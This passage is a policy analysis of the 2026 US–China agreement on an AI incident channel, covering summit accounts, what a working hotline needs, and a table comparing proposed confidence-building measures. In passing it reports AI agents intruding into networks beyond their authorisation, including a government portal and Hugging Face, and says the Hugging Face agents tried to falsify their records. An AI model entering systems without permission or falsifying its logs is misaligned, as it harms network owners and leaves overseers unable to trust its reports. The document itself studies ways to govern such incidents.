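These accounts agree far better than those of the Woodside and Lima meetings, where only the Americans said the AI talks were about risk. The main difference is that the White House said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept "AI". Neither account gives details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

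Trump set limits on the exchange almost immediately, telling reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Accident warnings are compatible with that position, but joint safety research might not be. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

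The Chinese government also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. This work has led to more meetings than the AI channel has. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Differing views within the American administration had slowed the memorandum, which was still unfinished in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). It is unclear which channel the governments would use if an AI system caused a military incident.

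### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the channel more fully on 10 November, at a National Committee on US–China Relations dinner in New York. He said the two countries were creating a direct line so that each could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying they also expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner, and ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports general remarks by him on cooperation and managing differences.

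Under the September proposal, governments would report incidents that could threaten national security, whereas under Bessent's November description they would report serious incidents caused by their own country's models. The November version would require the United States to tell China about a runaway American agent. But if criminals in a third country used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack an American bank, it is less clear that China would have to warn anyone, or would even know about the attack.

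Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. In Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

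AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further in an interview with CNBC that day. He said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and he added that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Governments would apply these two phrases very differently. A drone that changes course to avoid a missile has made a military decision, but few people would call the maneuver a major military action.

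VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement appears much broader than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but both governments published the Lima sentence in nearly the same words, so either can quote it to the other. Only an American official has described the Shenzhen understanding, and Xi's published remark about human control does not mention armed forces. Until China confirms the understanding, neither country's commanders have a text to follow or rely on.

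### Did the November dialogue take place?

As of early December, there was no public confirmation that the dialogue had taken place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing the meeting within the trade consultations. On 24 November, a note on Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, with Bessent in the room, and the commitment in the American text was only to an "exchange" by November, so the White House could argue that it had kept its word. But the presidents met for an hour, with trade, Taiwan and Iran also on the agenda, which is a poor substitute for a working session on incident reports.

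The channel appears to be unfinished too. On 10 November Bessent said the two governments were still creating it. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials have not announced a list of contacts, a test or a first warning, though they may have exchanged telephone numbers privately.

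### What a working channel needs

The governments would first have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Her categories would help officials decide what to say, since a government has to explain an accident at one of its own companies but may not have known about a criminal's attack beforehand. Neither category covers a commercial agent that goes wrong while working for a customer. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely trigger that would cover this case: an autonomous agent gaining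 unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country.

Triolo's trigger needs a threshold, because many intrusions are trivial. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This would keep the number of calls small, but it would exclude an agent that quietly copies files and damages nothing, which is the kind of intrusion a government would most easily mistake for espionage. If the threshold were very low, officials would receive so many reports that they would soon stop reading them. The columnist on Huxiu cites a British count of 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July alone.

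He also says that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China does not want one country to define the threshold alone. One answer would be for either government to send a short written notice about any unauthorised entry into the other's networks, and to telephone only when a case could not wait. Sisson says that both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

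Someone has to be on duty to receive the message. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends named contacts, a shared way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so that the two sides can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Triolo would add technical staff, either in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The American institute could take on this work, but its likely Chinese counterpart is an association whose authority is uncertain. Technical staff could explain what an AI agent had done, but they would need quick access to officials who knew whether a military or intelligence service was behind it before they could rule that out.

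Past experience with such contacts is discouraging. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, the Chinese military refused an American call about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

Even a well-staffed office can only pass on incidents it knows about. Triolo thinks both governments would first need rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore likewise says the proposal is missing private-sector involvement. California's reporting law does not fill the gap, because the state has no part in the talks with China. Abiri suggests that the dialogue turn next to a different topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules might prevent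 some incidents, but the governments would still need to hear about the rest.

Companies and governments will report less if they fear what the other side might learn. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension but will last only if it protects sensitive information. A first notice could cover just which systems the agent reached, when, whether the company has stopped it, and whether any government body was involved. It would not have to name the model or describe its methods. However, the network's defenders will want to know how the agent got in so they can close the gap, and a full answer might show a rival what the model can do.

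Checking a warning is the hardest part, and the analysts quoted here do not propose a method for it. The recipient could confirm the intrusion by matching the times and addresses in the notice against its own records, but it still could not tell whether anyone had ordered it. A spy agency whose operation had been exposed could blame a runaway AI agent, and a government that had heard that excuse once would be less likely to believe it when it was true. Records from the company may not settle the matter either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. Outside evaluators could help, as they did with OpenAI's agents, but that investigation took days on site, which would be too slow for the first hours of a crisis.

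### If the portal had been Chinese

An OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's portal in June 2026, and Canberra received a report about it in September. Australia had good reason to be annoyed by the delay, but it is an American ally and its AI institute tests models alongside the American one, so it had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. China would have had much more reason to suspect one in a similar incident, and in June it had no channel with the United States for discussing AI incidents.

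If the channel Bessent described had already existed and the agent had entered a Chinese health data portal instead, American officials would first have had to decide whether the incident was reportable. It clearly would have been under Triolo's trigger, but it would probably have fallen below Chan's threshold if the agent had disrupted nothing. Under the September wording, it would have depended on whose national security was at stake, since an American official might have seen a minor breach of a data site where a Chinese official saw a foreign system among citizens' health records.

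The American official could not have made this decision until he knew about the intrusion. If the company had taken as long to report it as in the Australian case, he would have had nothing to send through the channel from June to September. Chinese security staff might have found the intruder in the meantime and traced it to an American company. They could then have used the channel to ask what was happening, but the person who answered in Washington would have known less than they did, and a truthful "we don't know" would have sounded evasive.

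The report would not have arrived until September, the month of Xi's state visit. Officials on both sides would have been tempted to keep it quiet until the visit was over, which is a good argument for a fixed deadline. That same month, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Chinese officials could have checked the report against their own logs and confirmed that the agent had entered their systems, but they would have had to take the US government's word that nobody had sent it.

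This would probably not have started a war. Governments often accuse each other of cyber-espionage, and the likely result would have been a protest, bad publicity and perhaps a cancelled meeting. The danger would have been greater if the agent had entered a power grid's control system, or if Chinese and American ships had been facing each other near Taiwan at the time. Then a warning within an hour would have been far more useful, even if China could not verify it.

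Of the six requirements, a duty on companies to report would have made the most difference in this case. Better definitions and telephone lines would not have helped, because the government had no information to pass on. Washington and Beijing could each impose that duty at home without the other's consent.

### Is a thin channel worth having?

The September analysis in War on the Rocks cautiously supports the dialogue and the channel, but stresses that they include no means of enforcement or verification and are therefore not arms control. Governments can also stop complying. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document requires. Officials can keep holding negotiations for their own sake, without making anyone safer. Such measures are also unlikely to deter a government that wants a conflict.

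The same analysis describes dangers that an incident channel would do little to reduce. In simulated crises, some language models, including one from DeepSeek, have recommended nuclear options more readily than others. A model that recommends escalation to a general may be working as its developer intended, so nobody would think to report it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. That speed would also leave less time for a call.

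Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, focuses on how governments could prove their intentions. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction" for cases like OpenAI's. But if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, he does not see how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Chinese portal raises the same difficulty, which a hotline alone cannot solve.

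Others doubt that the two governments will go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Harjani thinks a notification system is well within reach, but he questions whether the governments will use it effectively and expects it to change little about the competition.

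One reason to go ahead anyway is that a channel requires so little. Sun argues that the two countries need not trust each other first, only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. War on the Rocks adds that shared expectations can be useful even when a government breaks them. If China had promised to report runaway agents and then failed to report one, American officials would have learned something about its intentions or its competence.

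Governments can also find new uses for an old channel, as they did with the Cold War hotline. The hotline, set up in 1963, eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 to exchange messages about nuclear forces. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to crises involving computer networks. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

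These arguments justify a modest channel, as long as neither government uses it as a reason to do nothing more. It would help most in the first hours after an accident, when a foreign government has to decide how to react and knows almost nothing. Even an unverified message would give that government a reason to wait and a claim to check against its own records. The channel needs staff and a rule about when to use it before it can do this. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks of advanced AI. The Australian intrusion would be a good subject, because both sides could discuss what they would have wanted to hear, and when, without either having to admit a fault in its own networks. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

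## Which measures recur, which are missing and which governments have adopted

The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop proposed crisis hotlines in 2023, and the United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents. UNIDIR's ten measures, published between those dates, do not include a hotline. Comparing the lists measure by measure can show whether governments have adopted other measures that some lists omit, and whether they tend to adopt the ones experts propose most often.

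### Nine texts compared

In the table below, a text "names" a measure if it proposes it as a step in its own right. It "implies" a measure if it mentions it only as an example, as part of another proposal, or under a vaguer name. Otherwise the table marks the measure as absent. The table counts only proposals, not historical background or remarks made in discussion. The coding is original to this comparison, and several marks are close calls.

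The workshop names hotlines as a measure. Horowitz and Scharre mention one only as a possible part of their incidents agreement, which would let armed forces consult each other, "including potentially a hotline". The Political Declaration contains no hotline or similar measure. Neither does the list by Puscas, although delegates at her workshop suggested a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. China's Action Plan includes an undefined "emergency response", which at most implies a hotline.

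Hotlines get the highest uptake grade, "between rivals", because the US and Chinese governments both published the agreement. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the result "nuclear-hotline-style", but the only commitment in the official sentences it quotes is to a "bilateral communication channel". The table records the hotline as agreed in principle because there is no sign that it is in operation.

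Shoker and colleagues cite Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement" as a forerunner of incident sharing, but the agreement mostly sets rules for how drones behave when they meet. It counts as implying incident reports only because it includes consultation when questions arise.

The table is complete for four of the nine texts: Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper, the 2023 workshop proceedings, the Political Declaration and UNIDIR's 2024 list. It may omit measures that appear in the other five: the Seoul Blueprint, Siddiqui and colleagues' 2025 topics for US–China talks, China's 2025 Action Plan, the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, and the 2026 pacing proposals (the employees' letter and Amodei's September plan). The totals out of nine are therefore minimums.

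| Measure | 2021 paper | 2023 workshop | Declaration | UNIDIR 2024 | Other five | Total, at least | Highest uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official or military dialogue | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Siddiqui, UN report (named); pacing (implied) | 7 | Between rivals (Geneva, 2024) |
| Common tests or standards | Named | Named | Absent | Named | Siddiqui, Action Plan (named); pacing (implied) | 6 | Among partners (network of institutes) |
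| Routine incident reports | Implied | Named | Absent | Implied | Action Plan, pacing (implied) | 5 | Domestic only (California, 2026) |
| Unofficial expert talks | Named | Implied | Absent | Named | Siddiqui, Action Plan (named) | 5 | Not graded; rivals' experts do meet |
| Openness about testing and approval | Named | Named | Implied | Named | | 4 | Among partners (network guidance, 2026) |
| Published principles or strategies | Named | Absent | Named | Named | Blueprint (named) | 4 | Between rivals (Bletchley, 2023) |
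| Civilian research on AI safety | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | Siddiqui, Action Plan (implied) | 4 | Among partners (Britain and the US, 2024) |
| Hotline or warning line | Implied | Named | Absent | Absent | Action Plan (implied) | 3 | Between rivals (agreed in principle, 2026) |
| Joint red teaming | Absent | Named | Absent | Implied | Siddiqui (implied) | 3 | Among partners (joint testing exercises) |
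| Human control of nuclear use | Named | Absent | Absent | Implied | Blueprint (named) | 3 | Between rivals (Lima, 2024) |
| Table-top exercises | Absent | Named | Absent | Implied | | 2 | Among partners (regional consultations, 2025) |
| Content provenance | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Siddiqui (named) | 2 | Domestic only (China and the EU) |
| Rules for autonomous systems that meet | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | | 2 | None |
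| Help for states without expertise | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Action Plan (named) | 2 | Among partners (China's training offers) |
| System cards | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | | 1 | Domestic only (White House commitments, 2023) |

Only two measures, official dialogue and openness about how states test and approve their systems, appear in all four fully coded texts. The 2021 paper, the workshop and UNIDIR each name eight of the fifteen measures. UNIDIR shares seven of its eight with the 2021 paper and only two with the workshop. Although Puscas had widened the UNIDIR project beyond military AI, her list resembles the 2021 paper's military list much more than the workshop's list for foundation models.

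The Declaration includes only two of the measures, dialogue and published principles. This fits the Pentagon's description of it as part of an effort to build "strong norms" (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Most of the steps it covers take place within a single armed force, so few of these rows apply to it.

The choice of rows affects the counts. The table leaves out a few measures that only one text contains, such as Horowitz and Scharre's proposal to mark drones with paint or lights. Splitting "common tests or standards" into several rows would make that measure look less popular. The totals are good enough to separate measures that nearly every text includes from those that hardly any do, but a difference of one means little.

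### Repetition does not predict adoption

Common tests and standards appear in at least six texts, but only partner governments have adopted them. Rivals have agreed to hotlines and human control of nuclear use, though each appears in only three texts. The four measures that have reached the highest grade are dialogue, published principles, human control of nuclear use and incident hotlines. A government can agree to any of these without letting foreigners examine a model. Measures that would let foreigners examine one have been adopted only among partners or domestically.

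The highest grade is generous. The Geneva talks were held once, the Lima meeting produced one sentence, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether anyone answers the incident line. The column shows how far governments have taken a measure, not how well it works.

The table leaves out the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which only Bessent has described. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, his wording changed within one interview, from "any military decisions" to the launch of any "major military operation".

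Trump was even vaguer. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that he called minimal safeguards a positive thing but, when a reporter asked what they would be, said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The Lima sentence is narrower, but both governments published it, so Lima is credited in the table.

### Why the same measures come back

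Measures often recur because they require little of governments. Horowitz and Scharre call unofficial talks low-risk because they commit nobody to anything, though this also limits their benefit. They say much the same about common testing standards, which reveal no key information and limit nobody's capabilities. The delegates Puscas surveyed rated a promise to write a national strategy as the most acceptable measure, and a government can keep that promise on its own. An author who wants governments to adopt at least part of a list has good reason to include such measures.

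Authors also borrow from the same precedents. Horowitz and Scharre modeled their rules for drones on the 1972 naval agreement, and UNIDIR's proposed code of conduct also uses the phrase "rules of the road". The workshop took its four families from the UN's repository of military measures, its incident office from computer emergency response teams and its large exercises from NATO. System cards and provenance came from the software industry and had no Cold War model, which may be why the lists by military specialists leave them out.

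The authors also know each other's work and often know each other. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed Horowitz and Scharre's paper before publication. She then joined Horowitz and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR on a panel about CBMs in March 2021 (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). The workshop proceedings have two authors from CSET and two from CNAS, and cite Horowitz and Scharre as well as Puscas's 2022 framing paper. Lauren Kahn, whom Horowitz and Scharre thank for help with their paper, later reviewed Puscas's study of risks alongside Sarah Shoker.

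These ties are proper and hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean that a measure found in three of these texts does not have the backing of three independent groups. The Chinese Action Plan is better evidence of wide support because its drafters came from outside this circle. Like most of the lists, it includes common tests and unofficial talks. It may also include incident reports, depending on how its sentence on risk information is read.

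### What the lists leave out

Some gaps concern events that hardly anyone expected when the first lists appeared, and others concern familiar problems that the lists mention without proposing a measure.

Notice of large training runs would be the closest AI equivalent of the oldest European measure, advance notice of a military exercise. A government would tell others when one of its companies began training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. None of the four fully coded texts proposes this. The closest is Siddiqui and colleagues' suggestion that unofficial groups discuss registering models. One drawback is that notice would reveal who has chips, which China has reason to hide. Another is that any threshold would soon be outdated. Shoker and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that better algorithms and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would weaken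 controls based on hardware.

Internal use is also a gap, because most measures for general-purpose models begin when a company releases a model or is about to. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects also focuses on release. A rule that depended on a public release would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were taking part in a safety exercise. Amodei's plan does cover internal use, since his outside evaluators would work inside the company throughout, but a foreign government would learn what they found only if they published it.

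The pacing proposals also introduced the topic of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The employees' letter focuses on it. The earlier lists do not mention it, nor does either government's account of the September agreement. A confidence-building measure might start with each government publishing a rough figure for how much of this work its leading companies have automated. Companies would object that the figure helped competitors, and each would probably measure it differently.

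AI agents that cross borders would fit fairly easily into Horowitz and Scharre's framework, although they wrote about drones. Their incidents agreement relies on behaviour that others can observe, and a careful defender can observe an intrusion into a computer network. Their marking proposal could extend to agents, with each legitimate agent carrying a signed identifier that names the company responsible for it. They also warn that a signal people trust but misread may be worse than none, which applies here because a spy agency that stole the signing key could give its own software a company's identifier. The 2023 workshop could have taken up the subject, but it had excluded cyber risks from its scope.

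Only Siddiqui and colleagues list the theft of model weights, proposing that the two governments discuss how to prevent it. Shoker and colleagues mention weights only in passing, noting that an attacker who has them can more easily trick a model with hidden instructions. Discussing theft prevention is awkward between rivals, since one government may suspect the other of stealing weights. But both have an interest in keeping weights from terrorists and criminals, which is how Siddiqui and colleagues frame the topic. The security standard proposed by Bucknall and colleagues would serve the same purpose without revealing any company's defences.

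None of the nine texts is known to propose advance notice of an open-weight release, even though nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Action Plan encourages open-source sharing. A footnote in the workshop proceedings illustrates the problem with GPT-4chan, a version of the open model GPT-J fine-tuned on posts from the 4chan message board. Hugging Face hosted it, then restricted access and later removed it. The model had a model card, but the card did nothing to make it safer. With a few weeks' notice, other governments could test a model's dangerous abilities before release and prepare their defences. China's leading developers publish far more of their models than America's do, so most of the notices would come from China, and Beijing would want something in return.

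Few of the lists include ways to check what a state declares. Horowitz and Scharre solve the problem for drones by relying on behaviour that others can see. The pacing proposals offer outside evaluators and research on verification tools. The workshop proceedings have a section on observation and verification but propose no method for checking models. They also list the Biological Weapons Convention among treaties with third-party verification, which is odd because the convention has no inspectorate and depends largely on forms that few states submit. None of UNIDIR's ten measures covers checking. A list can still be useful without a way to check declarations, but the measures that most need checking, such as system cards shared between adversaries, will then persuade only those who already trust the author.

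### Did the lists influence governments?

If they did, there should be traces in what governments wrote, whom they employed and when they acted.

The two governments each describe the incident channel in one sentence and cite no sources. Diplomatic texts rarely do, so this proves little either way. Comparing the details is a better test. Workshop participants discussed how to define an incident, who would collect reports and how to protect trade secrets. The public agreement includes only the general idea of a channel, which American officials could have taken from many places.

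The wording of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* suggests that it is based largely on the Pentagon's own rules. Horowitz and Scharre reprint the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020 in an appendix, and each has a counterpart in the Declaration. The principles are appropriate care, little unintended bias, auditable methods and data, "explicit, well-defined uses" with testing throughout a system's life, and a way to switch the system off. Six of the nine measures that the endorsing states divided among working groups closely follow the text of these principles. The United States was already urging other countries to adopt a seventh, legal review.

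Shoker and colleagues cite the first version of the Declaration, published six months before their workshop proceedings, and suggest that governments add the workshop's measures to it. They describe the participants' support for joint red teaming as in "(coincidental) alignment" with a public test of models that the White House announced in May 2023. They also say that some of their suggestions were already being developed as consumer protections. This was true of content labels, which China and the EU later required for reasons unrelated to the workshop's list.

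The best evidence that the lists influenced governments is that some of the people who wrote them also worked in government. Horowitz and Scharre had both worked on policy at the Pentagon before they wrote their paper, and Horowitz returned from 2022 to 2024 to work on emerging technologies, while American officials were launching and revising the Declaration. He may well have carried ideas with him. But people like Horowitz and Scharre also bring ideas out of government, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. For example, their paper quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who rejected automatic nuclear retaliation in 2019 when he was head of the Pentagon's AI centre. Horowitz and Scharre also assumed that most states would promise human control of nuclear weapons only if they already practised it. When Biden and Xi made that promise in 2024, the United States at least was restating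 an old position.

Puscas has briefed the UN Secretary-General's advisory board about CBMs for AI, which is the one documented link between a list and an official UN body. The board's recommendations are due in 2027. If they resemble her ten measures, that will be much stronger evidence of influence than any available now.

The timing of the incident channel favours the view that new capabilities and accidents, rather than published proposals, moved governments. The workshop published its list in August 2023. Three months later Xi reportedly showed interest in an emergency line, which may reflect the list's influence, but no line followed. The Trump administration then let the subject drop, although all the proposals were in print. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The newspaper attributed the change to alarm in both capitals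 over Anthropic's model Mythos. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair".

No new list appeared in those weeks to explain the reversal. The agents' intrusions over the summer gave officials a concrete reason to write something down. Outside experts were commenting on the plan by the time the presidents met. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discussed an incident line that American officials had already announced. The three writers' employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, had contributed an author to the 2023 list and runs a project on crisis communications, so its staff had thought about such lines for years. The article does not show that officials had consulted them.

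Alarm better explains when the governments acted than what they chose. Officials could have only tightened export controls, or demanded inspections, but they chose a communication line. The senior official who described it in May compared it to channels the two countries already had on other subjects. The experts had copied the same kind of arrangement. Both groups followed a diplomatic practice dating to 1963, and a hotline would probably have been among the first suggestions in 2026 even without a workshop in 2023.

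The lists may still have made the choice easier by keeping the idea under discussion and giving officials a respectable name for it. Such influence leaves few traces, and the public record neither confirms it nor rules it out. The lists are most likely to have a visible effect on the questions that American and Chinese officials still have to settle: what counts as an incident and who should receive the reports. The workshop raised both questions but did not answer them.
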